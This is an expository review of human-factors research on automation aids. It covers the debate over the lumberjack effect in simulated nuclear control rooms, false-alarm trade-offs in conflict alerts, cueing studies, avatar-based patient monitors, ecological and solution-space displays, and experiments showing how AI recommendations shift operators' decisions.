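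Onnasch and her co-authors concluded that there is no safe middle degree of automation, and that each increase probably brings some extra risk on return to manual control. Their data show the direction of this trade-off but not its size, which a designer would need to know. Suppose an aid saves $B$ seconds on each conflict while it works and costs $F$ extra seconds when it fails. If it fails on a fraction $p$ of conflicts, it saves time overall when

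$$(1-p)B > pF$$

If $B$ is 12 and $F$ is 25, the aid saves time as long as it fails on fewer than about a third of conflicts. This would be a poor reason to install it, because one loss of separation between aircraft matters far more than many saved seconds. A designer has to put a value on that harm and estimate its probability, and can't get either figure from ranks.

### A boundary that rests on two experiments

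The most influential claim in the meta-analysis is that operators become much more vulnerable to a failure once an aid relieves them of choosing what to do. Six of the experiments compared aids that help to analyse information with aids that help to select an action. For these six, Onnasch and her co-authors reported an average tau of +.68 for performance while the aid worked and −.90 for return to manual control, both further from zero than the averages for all the studies.

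They explained this by the generation effect: controllers who choose the turns themselves should know more about the aircraft if the aid stops.

Slides from a National Academies event apply this conclusion to design. They recommend that aids help operators diagnose problems and assess the situation rather than make decisions, and add that this reduces both the benefits of automation and the harm when it fails.

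However, only two of the six experiments measured return to manual control. Tau was −.82 in Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) and −1 in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011). Their average is −.91, close to the published −.90. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis.

Two experiments from one group are much weaker evidence than six independent ones, because they may share features of the task, training or scoring that make a proposed action especially harmful. Awareness fell as the degree of automation rose in the 2012 study (tau −.71) but showed no relationship with it in the 2011 study, so lost awareness can't easily explain the harm in both.

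These two studies also account for much of the overall result. Without them, the average tau for return to manual control weakens from −.34 to −.17 across the remaining seven experiments, and the probability of getting such a result by chance rises from .03 to about .14. The meta-analysis therefore did not establish that risk increases sharply between analysing information and selecting an action, although this is a reasonable hypothesis.

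### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four, which used military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots. Only one of the four had a figure for return to manual control, and three had a figure for situation awareness. All of these figures were zero.

These zeros are weak evidence. One of the military studies had six participants and another had three for each degree of automation, so both could easily have missed a real effect. In the study of controllers, twenty professionals tended to do better without a conflict-detection aid than with an unreliable one, but the p-value was .14, so the ranking method counted this as no relationship. The four studies provide hardly any evidence that professionals suffer from the lumberjack effect, but they don't show that professionals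 are immune to it.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with data from an experiment that other researchers had run in 2002 for a different purpose. Eight licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and behaviour of a whole nuclear power plant. They used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through the steps of a task and can carry out some of them. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

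For about the first half hour, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves, small valves that control the larger relief valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The crew was then supposed to close a block valve behind it. Next, the experimenters introduced a disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, in which the stuck valve could cause a loss of coolant and a rapid drop in temperature. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, the relief system operated again, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve again.

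Awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. This trend accounted for about 30% of the variation in the scores. The crews' workload, their response times and how well they handled the fault did not change significantly.

Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed another experiment from 2002, in a French simulator. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. This is a weaker test because most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system.

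### Whether the aid failed

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five points the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Their most important objection was that a valve in the plant had failed, while the procedure system had not. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid stops or gives wrong advice. An aid that helps crews manage faults might well improve their performance when a fault occurs, if the aid itself keeps working.

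Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve did stop the automated procedure, because the next step required the valve to be closed. From the crew's point of view, the automation had stopped working, whatever the cause.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers only breakdowns of the automated aid itself, which are often sudden and unexplained. The broad definition covers any unexpected behaviour by the automation, including behaviour its designers intended.

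They proposed classifying failures by cause. In an elementary failure, something inside the automation breaks, such as its software or power supply. In a systemic failure, the automation works as designed but goes wrong because of its connections to other equipment. In 2009, for example, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 indicated that the aircraft was already at ground level. The autothrottle reduced thrust as it would for a landing, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam. In an interaction breakdown, the design leaves operators unable to understand or predict the automation, for instance because it changes mode without a clear signal.

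In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wanted to widen the idea of automation failure further, to include failures in a whole system of several people and machines. This is a good way to investigate an accident, but it makes the lumberjack effect harder to test. If every bad outcome with an aid counts as an automation failure, researchers can no longer compare how hard different kinds of failure are to recover from.

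Jamieson and Skraaning are right that an aid can fail an operator without breaking, but their experiment differs from the case the lumberjack effect describes. A procedure system that stops because a valve has not closed also gives the crew a clue about the fault, which a system that wrongly recorded the valve as closed would have hidden. Their earlier table, from 2018, supports this distinction because they entered the crews' performance under routine work and left the column for return to manual control empty.

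### What the crews knew

The rise in awareness is also open to question. In a questionnaire after each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings, such as pressures or temperatures, had been. The experimenters scored awareness by how often these ratings agreed with those of process experts.

Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed. A good mental model of the plant might be enough to answer the questionnaire. Giving the questionnaire at the end of a scenario is also a problem, because by then the crew may have worked out what they had not understood at the critical moment.

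Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of awareness has strong validation for process control, and that freezing the simulation can disturb the work. Their colleagues had designed the questionnaire as a cheaper substitute for tracking whether operators looked at the most important displays. In two studies, the eye-tracking scores correlated with a freeze-probe test at a magnitude of about .5, but that correlation supports the eye-tracking method more than the questionnaire that replaced it. Jamieson and Skraaning also pointed out that the meta-analysis included very indirect measures of awareness. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't make their own measure better. Their result is best read as evidence that crews with more automation had a better idea of which readings mattered.

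The operators themselves, however, reported more difficulty working with the procedure system and more out-of-the-loop problems as the degree of automation rose. Both effects were statistically significant, and Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given them too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system, and that the lumberjack effect includes no prediction about how operators feel.

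The usual worry about self-ratings is that people overrate their awareness. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes an Australian study in which drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness, and recognised hazards more slowly than manual drivers. The nuclear crews made the opposite judgement, so overconfidence can't explain their ratings. They may have noticed that they were following the procedure less closely and still managed to deal with the fault.

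### How much a null result can show

Eight crews is a small sample for a study that reports no difference. If each crew works under two conditions, an experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is larger than one standard deviation of how much it varies between crews. A smaller difference could still matter in a nuclear plant.

Jamieson and Skraaning responded to this objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and calculated that this gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect. The effect of automation on response time and task performance was still far from significant, with p-values of .78 and .70. This makes a large effect in these crews unlikely but does not rule out a small one, because any such calculation depends on the effect size the researchers assume.

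Every scenario also involved a stuck relief valve, so a crew that had seen the first one might have expected the others. Jamieson and Skraaning found that not all crews learned the solution and that some never found it. But the repetition still reduced the surprise, and designers worry most about an aid that fails unexpectedly after years of reliability.

Wickens and colleagues' last objection was that the study did not measure routine performance. It therefore could not test the full trade-off, which requires showing whether the more automated procedures helped when nothing was wrong. The omission matters less for the other half of the lumberjack effect, worse performance after a failure, since researchers can compare crews' performance after a failure without knowing how well they did before it.

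The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a general prediction that designers are supposed to rely on, so in their view a few realistic experiments that don't show the effect are enough to cast doubt on it. Its defenders claim only that more automation makes a poor recovery more likely, not certain. The second version is more plausible but harder to disprove. Wickens and colleagues point out that aviation accident reports often mention lost awareness. But investigators mostly study flights that went wrong, so their reports can't show how often crews recover after a highly automated aid fails.

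### Later experiments

Recent experiments add some support for the lumberjack effect but have not settled whether it applies to professionals. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave participants in a simulated air traffic control task a conflict-detection aid with either a lower or a higher degree of automation. When the aid failed to resolve a conflict, participants with the lower degree resolved it faster. The experiment tested a failure of the aid itself, as Wickens and colleagues had asked, but the task was much simpler than running a nuclear plant.

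In a similar experiment with 192 participants, one aid highlighted conflicts and a more automated one resolved them. Each aid failed once. Participants missed the failure more often with the highlighting aid, apparently because they had come to rely on it to direct their attention. The degree of automation alone therefore doesn't predict how well people will notice that something is wrong.

To meet both sides' requirements, a nuclear experiment would need licensed crews, several degrees of automation, and an aid that unexpectedly gives wrong guidance or stops working. It would also have to measure what the crews knew just before the failure. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a facility intended for this general kind of study. Such studies are becoming more urgent because operators of new reactors have an economic reason to automate more of the work.

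### Claims that survive the dispute

More automation usually improves performance while the aid is working. This is the strongest result in the meta-analysis, and Jamieson and Skraaning found the same benefit in the French simulator. In one of the military studies, however, performance was worse with more automation.

In simple laboratory tasks, people also tend to recover less well when an aid fails if it had been doing more of the work. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis supports predictions for simple work, but they object to applying these predictions to control rooms. Wickens and colleagues agree that whether the predictions apply there remains an open question.

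More automation does not always reduce awareness. Awareness fell in five of the eleven studies that measured it, showed no clear change in four and rose in two. The nuclear experiment would be a third study with a rise if its questionnaire counts as a measure of awareness. There is not yet good evidence that the harm to awareness increases sharply when an aid begins to recommend actions.

Both sides' arguments also imply that the kind of failure matters. Even a highly automated aid can help a crew handle a fault in the plant, as long as the aid keeps working. When the aid itself is wrong, operators need knowledge from another source, and the degree of automation is only one factor in whether they have it.

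## Cues and displays that give an overview

An aid can save operators effort before a decision and still leave the decision to them, which is one way to preserve the knowledge they need when the aid is wrong. Cues can do this, and so can overview displays, which gather scattered information so that operators can quickly see the state of the whole system. Some displays also show the limits within which operators can choose an action.

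| Form of help | What goes in | What the operator sees | Step it saves | Step it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention cue | A measurement and a threshold | A highlight, flash or sound | Searching for what needs attention | Finding out why, and responding |
| Overview display | Many separate readings | One picture of the whole | Reading and combining the values | Explaining the pattern, and responding |
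| Display of limits | The current state, plus the rules or physical laws that apply | Safe and unsafe regions | Working out which actions are possible | Choosing one |

### Where to set the threshold

Every cue depends on a detector that calculates some quantity, such as the predicted separation between two aircraft, and compares it with a threshold. If air traffic software highlights only pairs predicted to pass within five nautical miles of each other, it will miss some real conflicts, because a pair with a predicted separation of six miles may end up four miles apart. A threshold of ten miles would catch nearly all of these pairs, but it would also highlight many aircraft that were never in danger. Unless the predictions improve, the designer can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.

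Designers of safety systems usually accept the false alarms, since a missed conflict is far worse than an unnecessary look at the screen. But when danger is rare, false alarms soon outnumber real ones. Suppose an event is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The detector catches 99% of events and gives a false alarm in 5% of the checks without one. In 100,000 checks there are 100 events, which produce 99 correct cues, and the other 99,900 checks produce 4,995 false ones. The share of cues that are real is

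$$\frac{99}{99 + 4{,}995} \approx 0.019$$

or about 2%. The operator has to look into about fifty false alarms for each real event.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more events. The next table is based on the assumption that the detector's readings follow two bell curves of equal width, one for checks with an event and one for checks without. The first row shows the detector described above, and the other rows show it with higher thresholds.

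| Threshold | Events caught (of 100) | Events missed | False cues in 100,000 checks | Share of cues that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| Strict | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |

Even at the strict setting, which misses almost one event in five, most cues are false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) made the same point about very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, and added that operators often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all.

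Ignoring some cues can be a sensible way to manage workload. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while an aid alerted them to nearby traffic. As the aid gave more false alerts, the students followed fewer of them and did better at the flying task.

Professionals do not always stop trusting a detector that is often wrong. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 real conflict alerts, of which 47% were false. Centres with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert came, so they were evidently still finding conflicts themselves. A controller who already knows about both aircraft can probably judge an alert at a glance.

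False alarms unrelated to the actual traffic are harder to tolerate. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, studied a system in West African upper airspace. Experts judged 313 of its 315 short-term conflict alerts over eleven months to be false. One cause was that the system combined data from misaligned position sensors. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% reported that false alerts increased their workload and 38% reported that the alerts reduced their situation awareness, though these are the controllers' own impressions. The cause is important for any cue because the detector applies its threshold to whatever data it receives, so a conflict between two misplaced radar tracks produces the same warning as a real one.

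### Cueing what the operator has overlooked

Eye tracking gives fairly direct evidence of which mental step a cue saves. In *Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks* (2024), people monitoring several drones looked at a critical reading sooner when the display highlighted it, but the highlight did not significantly change how long they looked at it or how often they returned to it. *Errors in visual search* similarly found that cues work mainly by getting people to look at places they would otherwise have skipped.

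Highlighting a problem does little for an operator who is already looking at it. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested an aid that cues operators only to events they have not looked at. Twenty-five military students commanded a simulated mission to bring a convoy through hostile territory. They watched four large displays, supervised three drones searching for missiles, and decided when to stop or reroute the convoy. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map display. If a student did not look at an important event, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the aid showed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink.

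The aid's three-second wait is also a threshold. If it were shorter, the aid would cue things the student was about to look at anyway, but if it were longer, the student would learn of a lost drone later.

Each student did one mission with the aid and one without. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with half the points for the convoy's remaining health, 35% for time and 15% for reporting late air strikes. Students scored significantly higher with the aid (F = 7.19, p = .013). This corresponds to a partial eta squared of about 0.24, so the aid accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in scores after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.14 large, although an estimate from 25 people is rough.

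The gain appeared only among students who first did the mission without the aid. Those who started with the aid scored about the same both times. Jei and colleagues suggest that students benefited most from the aid once they were familiar with the task, but a practice effect could also explain the pattern. Suppose the aid adds five points and having done an earlier mission adds five. Students who get the aid second then improve by ten points, while those who get it first score the same both times. In that case the aid helps everyone equally, and the average over both orders is a fair estimate of its effect. Jei and colleagues recommend a further experiment in which each person does only one version, which would separate the two explanations.

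The experiment did not measure situation awareness. One student said the messages made them feel "a little more secure and aware", but 88% of the students reported not noticing the cues. The experimenters interrupted each mission twice, and the aid did not significantly shorten the time students took to make their first decision after returning. With the aid, students spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar (a median of 13 seconds instead of 19), perhaps because the convoy was in less trouble. This was one of two significant differences among sixteen eye-tracking comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The students may have known more about the mission or just reacted sooner to the events that the aid covered.

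An eye tracker also can't tell whether a student has noticed what they looked at, so a student who glanced at the right part of the map while thinking about something else would not get a cue.

### Events without a cue

Cues can make people worse at finding unmarked targets. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, had 163 people look for a letter T among Ls on a grainy background that imitated a mammogram. A third of the images contained a T. One group had no cues. For the other two groups, every image with a T also had a red circle, which marked the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other, and marked an L the rest of the time.

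| Group | Found the T when the circle marked it | Found the T when the circle marked an L | Found the T overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circles | | | 63% |
| Circle right 75% of the time | 89% | 42% | 78% |
| Circle right 25% of the time | 84% | 62% | 67% |

The more reliable circle helped overall. But when it marked the wrong letter, people missed more than half of the Ts, and they would have done considerably better without a circle. Moher and colleagues think this happened because people stopped searching too soon, which they call early quitting. The unreliable circle didn't cause this harm, presumably because people had learned to keep looking.

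Designers therefore face a tradeoff, because a more reliable cue catches more events but makes people more likely to overlook the events it misses. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) reports a similar pattern among sixteen military personnel who searched terrain for camouflaged targets. Cues helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. They noticed more of the unexpected targets when the cues were only 75% reliable.

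Nicoll (2024), in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, tested whether cues for some events make people miss other events that are never cued. Participants in a military video game clicked on any threat they saw. In two of three experiments, reliable cues for the common threats made people more likely to miss a rare threat that appeared only once. In the other experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and misses tended to rise only slightly. People may keep looking for an uncued threat once they have seen it, but an operator may get only one chance to notice a new kind of failure.

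### Eleven vital signs in one figure

A cue draws attention to one problem, but an operator also has to know how the whole process is doing. In many control rooms, the relevant readings are scattered. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) described grid operators who had to supervise dozens of screens, and argued that this approach could not cope with increasingly complex grids. They wanted a single interface that would sort information by task.

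Conventional patient monitors show anaesthetists each vital sign as a separate number or wave. At arm's length, the eye sees sharply enough to read only in an area about two centimetres across, so anaesthetists have to read the numbers one after another, compare each with its normal range and combine the results. During an operation, they typically look at the monitor for only one or two seconds at a time.

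Tscholl, Rössler and colleagues (2020), in *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology*, describe an alternative they developed in Zurich, inspired by cockpit displays that draw the terrain ahead as a pilot would see it on a clear day. The software sorts each of eleven vital signs into categories such as too low, normal and too high, and shows the results on an animated figure of the patient, or avatar. The avatar's skin turns purple when blood oxygen is low, and ice crystals appear when the patient is cold. Its body pulses at the patient's heart rate and expands when blood pressure is high. A single look can therefore convey several vital signs. Eye tracking in *The Mechanisms Responsible for Improved Information Transfer in Avatar-Based Patient Monitoring* found that anaesthetists looked at more vital signs in the same time with the avatar than with a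 conventional monitor, which supports this explanation.

The first comparison was *Using an animated patient avatar to improve perception of vital sign information* (Weiss, Seifert and colleagues, 2018), which showed 32 anaesthesia professionals both kinds of display for three or ten seconds and then asked them to recall the patient's state. A later experiment, *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor*, showed six patients at once and asked about the two who were critically ill. Both experiments measured workload with the NASA-TLX.

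| What participants saw | Vital signs recalled: conventional | Vital signs recalled: avatar | Workload: conventional | Workload: avatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient, 3 or 10 seconds | 5 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 76 | 60 |
| Six patients, 10 seconds | 7 of 22 | 11 of 22 | 77 | 67 |
| Six patients, 30 seconds | 15 of 22 | 16 of 22 | 60 | 60 |

When participants had thirty seconds to look, the two displays gave nearly the same result. The avatar saves reading time, so it helps most when time is short. It also helped when anaesthetists had to do mental arithmetic while watching, and when they could see the display only from the corner of the eye. In the last experiment, 28 of 30 participants did better with the avatar. *Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload* reports a test of an intensive care version with 25 nurses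 and 25 physicians. That version raised the rate of correct assessments by 25% and lowered workload by 7.6 points.

Unlike most studies of aids, these experiments found lower workload together with better awareness. But they mostly tested perception, the first level of awareness, and in a way that favoured the avatar. In the experiment with mental arithmetic, for instance, participants had to report whether each vital sign had been too low, safe or too high. The avatar shows these categories directly, while users of the conventional monitor must work them out from the numbers. A question about the exact blood pressure would have favoured the conventional monitor.

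Results were more mixed in a full-scale simulation, in which 52 anaesthesia teams managed ten-minute emergencies using the conventional monitor, the avatar or both side by side. At any given moment, teams with only the avatar were about 1.8 times as likely to name the correct cause of the emergency as teams with only the conventional monitor, which is evidence of better comprehension. However, teams did not carry out the critical tasks significantly faster with either new arrangement, and their workload ratings did not differ. They also found the avatar harder to use, although they had years of experience with the conventional monitor and hardly any with the avatar.

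Sorting the readings into categories saves effort but loses detail. A patient's blood pressure can fall from the top of the normal range to the bottom without changing the avatar. The versions in the experiments that Tscholl and colleagues review also did not show trends, so an anaesthetist would see the problem only when the value crossed a threshold. Tscholl and colleagues therefore recommend the avatar as a supplement to the numbers. A newer version uses AI to predict changes in vital signs and draws them as dashed shapes, which should help anaesthetists anticipate those changes. So far, researchers have published only the plan for testing it.

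When the oxygen sensor on a patient's finger slips, the wave on a conventional monitor often becomes ragged, and an anaesthetist who sees this will distrust the number beside it. The avatar can show that data are missing, but if the sensor delivers a wrong value, the avatar turns purple, as it would for a patient who really lacked oxygen.

Users also have to learn what the avatar's signs mean. In early versions, low oxygen turned the skin bright blue, which several anaesthetists took to mean that the patient was cold. Tscholl and colleagues compared two ways of teaching the final version. The odds of reading a vital sign correctly were nearly twice as high after individual instruction as after a half-hour class. For those taught in the class, the avatar's advantage in ten-second scenarios was no longer significant.

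### Making the limits visible

The avatar shows which values are abnormal but not how they depend on one another. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen based ecological interface design on these dependencies, proposing it in the late 1980s and early 1990s after research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. They reasoned that designers cannot foresee every fault in a complex plant, but a fault will break some constraint, such as a physical law or an operating limit. An operator who can see the constraints should therefore be able to detect faults that nobody planned for.

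The designers first describe the plant at five levels. For a cooling-water tank, the top level is its purpose, to keep water available. The second level is the laws that govern the tank, here the conservation of mass, and the third is the general processes of filling, storing and draining. The fourth is the equipment, such as pumps and valves, and the fifth is the equipment's location and appearance. Moving down the levels explains how the plant achieves something, and moving up explains why a part is there.

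Suppose 10 litres of water flow into the tank every second and 8 flow out. If the tank has a floor area of 4 square metres, the water level should rise by 3 centimetres a minute. A conventional panel shows the two flows and the level as three numbers, each of which may be within its normal range. An ecological display could draw the flows as two bars with a line joining their tops, whose slope shows which way the level should be moving. If the level is instead falling by 3 centimetres a minute, 4 litres a second are unaccounted for, and the operator can see at once that something is wrong without having to subtract one flow from the other. The operator still has to find out whether a pipe is leaking or a sensor is faulty.

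This depends on each quantity having its own sensor. If the plant has no sensor for the outflow, the software might calculate it from the inflow and the change in level. It would then show an outflow of 12 litres a second, and the flows would match the level perfectly. The leak wouldn't show because it would be included in the calculated outflow, which looks like a measurement.

### Room to turn

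Several air traffic control displays that grew out of ecological interface design show the solution space, meaning all the actions that would keep aircraft safely apart within the rules. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes three of them. The Solution Space Diagram marks in red the headings and speeds that would bring an aircraft too close to another. The Highly Interactive Problem Solver marks conflict zones along the planned route. The Travel Space Representation shows where the controller could add one waypoint, a point for the aircraft to fly through, without causing a conflict or too much delay. In 2024, the control centre in Maastricht, which manages high-altitude traffic, introduced a display based on the Solution Space Diagram.

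For the two aircraft at 35,000 feet whose paths will cross, the headings that would bring them too close can be calculated by hand. This example assumes that both are flying at 480 knots and that the northbound one would pass three miles away, just behind the other. If the northbound aircraft turns immediately and keeps its speed, any heading from about 3 degrees left to 13 degrees right of its present one would leave less than the required five miles between them. The Solution Space Diagram would mark these headings in red.

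An aid that recommends a turn of 20 degrees to the left gives the controller one safe option, which would separate the aircraft by almost 15 miles. The diagram shows that 4 degrees to the left would be enough, and that 14 degrees to the right would also work, which is useful if there is a thunderstorm on the left. The controller no longer has to calculate separations but still has to compare the options, and so has a reason to think about the surrounding traffic.

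The boundaries are only as accurate as the data used to draw them. Misaligned position sensors, like those in West Africa, would put the red area in the wrong place, and its edges would look just as sharp. Controllers also have to learn to read a diagram that shows headings and speeds rather than places on a map.

Zou and colleagues report that these displays helped controllers in earlier experiments, largely because they are easy to interpret. However, they do not necessarily make traffic more efficient, and controllers using them often miss the best solution. Most of the displays handle only simple manoeuvres, such as a detour through a single waypoint.

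Their own algorithm, developed at Delft University of Technology, looks for routes with several waypoints. It lays a grid over the airspace and finds the points the aircraft can reach in a straight line without turning too sharply, entering closed airspace or coming too close to another aircraft on its planned path. It then picks the most promising point, based on the flying time so far plus an estimate of the time remaining, and repeats from there until it reaches the exit point. With grid points 2.5 nautical miles apart in a Dutch sector, the fastest version took 3.2 milliseconds on average, quick enough for a controller to try out changes and see the consequences immediately. Another version takes about 27 times as long but can find safe routes that the faster one misses.

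Zou and colleagues call the algorithm interpretable because people can trace every step of its search and see which constraints ruled out the other routes. They did not test whether controllers would understand it better. A finished route is also a recommendation, which a controller can accept without looking at the safe region.

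## Cues and recommended solutions compared

When an aid highlights two aircraft whose paths will cross, the controller compares their altitudes and headings, sees the conflict, thinks of a few turns and chooses one. If the aid instead proposes turning the northbound aircraft twenty degrees left, the controller starts with that turn and looks for anything wrong with it. Researchers use the term "forward reasoning" for working from the facts to a decision, and "backward reasoning" for starting with a proposed decision and checking it against the facts.

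Checking one turn usually takes less work than finding and comparing several, so backward reasoning can save time. But it also limits what the controller looks at. A controller checking a left turn looks at the airspace to the left, and may forget that the eastbound pilot has just asked to descend, even though the descent would solve the problem without any turn. If the aid's turn is safe, the result is only a slightly worse solution. But if the military has just closed a block of airspace and the aid has no record of it, the controller has to think of the closure without any prompt from the screen.

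A cue doesn't guarantee forward reasoning, since a controller can respond to a highlight with the turn they always use. Cues can also be close to recommendations. For example, if a display marks three of four airports in red, most pilots will look at the fourth.

Only two experiments supported the 2014 meta-analysis's claim that the danger rises sharply once an aid selects actions. Several later studies have more directly compared recommended solutions with cues or other information.

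### How much evidence people ask for

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured whether a recommendation changes how much evidence people want before they say yes. The researchers showed 290 people sets of sixteen words, some of them deliberately misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no help. Another got a yes-or-no answer from the language model GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. A third could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but got no answer. A fourth got the answer with an explanation, and a fifth got the answer with tools for exploring other interpretations.

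Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they say yes. It needs two figures for each person: the hit rate $H$, which is the share of real themes they report, and the false alarm rate $F$, which is the share of absent themes they report. Then

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

where $Z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is higher when people tell real themes from false ones more reliably. The criterion, $c$, is the threshold of evidence. A positive value means that a person is cautious and would rather miss a theme than report one that isn't there.

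Without help, people were cautious, with a criterion of about 1.16. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Among people who explored the evidence without being given an answer, the criterion was only 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. Exploring the evidence took longer, though, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation.

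For someone with a sensitivity of 1, lowering the criterion from 1.16 to 0.97 would raise the share of real themes they find from 25% to 32% and their false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and give the example of a forensic analyst who might accuse the wrong suspect. The lower criterion might be an improvement for a controller looking for conflicts, because misses matter more than false alarms in that task.

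The experiment also leaves some doubt about whether exploring evidence differs from getting an answer. The two groups' criteria differed by only 0.10, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06, so chance could explain the gap. Benk and Miller add that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but no different criterion. That shows knowledge didn't change the criterion in general. To show that recommendations moved experts as much as novices, they would have to compare the size of the shift in experts with the size of the shift in novices.

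### Pilots choosing another airport

A crew that can't land at its destination has to choose another airport, sometimes within minutes. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built an aid for this decision and tested it with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. The pilots had a median of 2,500 flying hours. Each worked alone in a simulated Airbus A320, with the aid on a tablet beside the controls.

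All versions of the aid had a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runway, weather, flying time and fuel remaining on arrival. Eight pilots used each version.

| Version | During normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Map and table only |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Ranks the airports, marks up to three as recommended, and colours possible problems yellow or red |
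| Hints | Table with possible problems coloured | Same table, with the colours adjusted to the emergency |
| Both | Same as hints | Same as recommendations |

The aid ranked airports by adding up weighted scores for criteria such as fuel and crosswind. An airport lost more points for failing a criterion than it gained for exceeding one. This method is simpler than machine learning, but it used so many criteria that a pilot could hardly work out why one airport came first.

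Every pilot dealt with an engine failure, then a passenger's heart attack, and finally the closure of Hamburg airport about an hour before they were due to land there. In the last scenario, the aid's first recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But many other flights would also divert to Hanover, which was filling up, and the aid did not account for traffic. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the aid used only the information shown in the table. If a pilot brought up traffic, the experimenters confirmed that Hanover was running out of space.

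| Pilots (of 8) | No AI | Recommendations | Hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose Berlin | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose another airport | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues treat the first row as a measure of overreliance, which means following an aid when it is wrong or omits something important. Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to make this mistake as pilots with no AI. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight decrease in these mistakes to a very large increase. A one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, gave p = .02. The increases with hints alone and with both forms of help were not significant.

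None of these tests compares recommendations directly with hints. That comparison, with six mistakes for recommendations and four for hints, gives a one-sided probability of about .30. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that hints are safer, though the difference is in the direction Zhang and colleagues predicted.

The last row of the table also weakens the main result. Two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer, and never gave traffic as a reason. If they also overlooked the traffic, three of the eight pilots without AI missed it, against six with recommendations, and chance could easily produce that difference. The choice of Berlin is clearer evidence that the aid influenced pilots, because seven of the eight without AI went there and none of those with recommendations did. A split that extreme would occur by chance about once in 700 experiments,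 although Zhang and colleagues did not plan this comparison.

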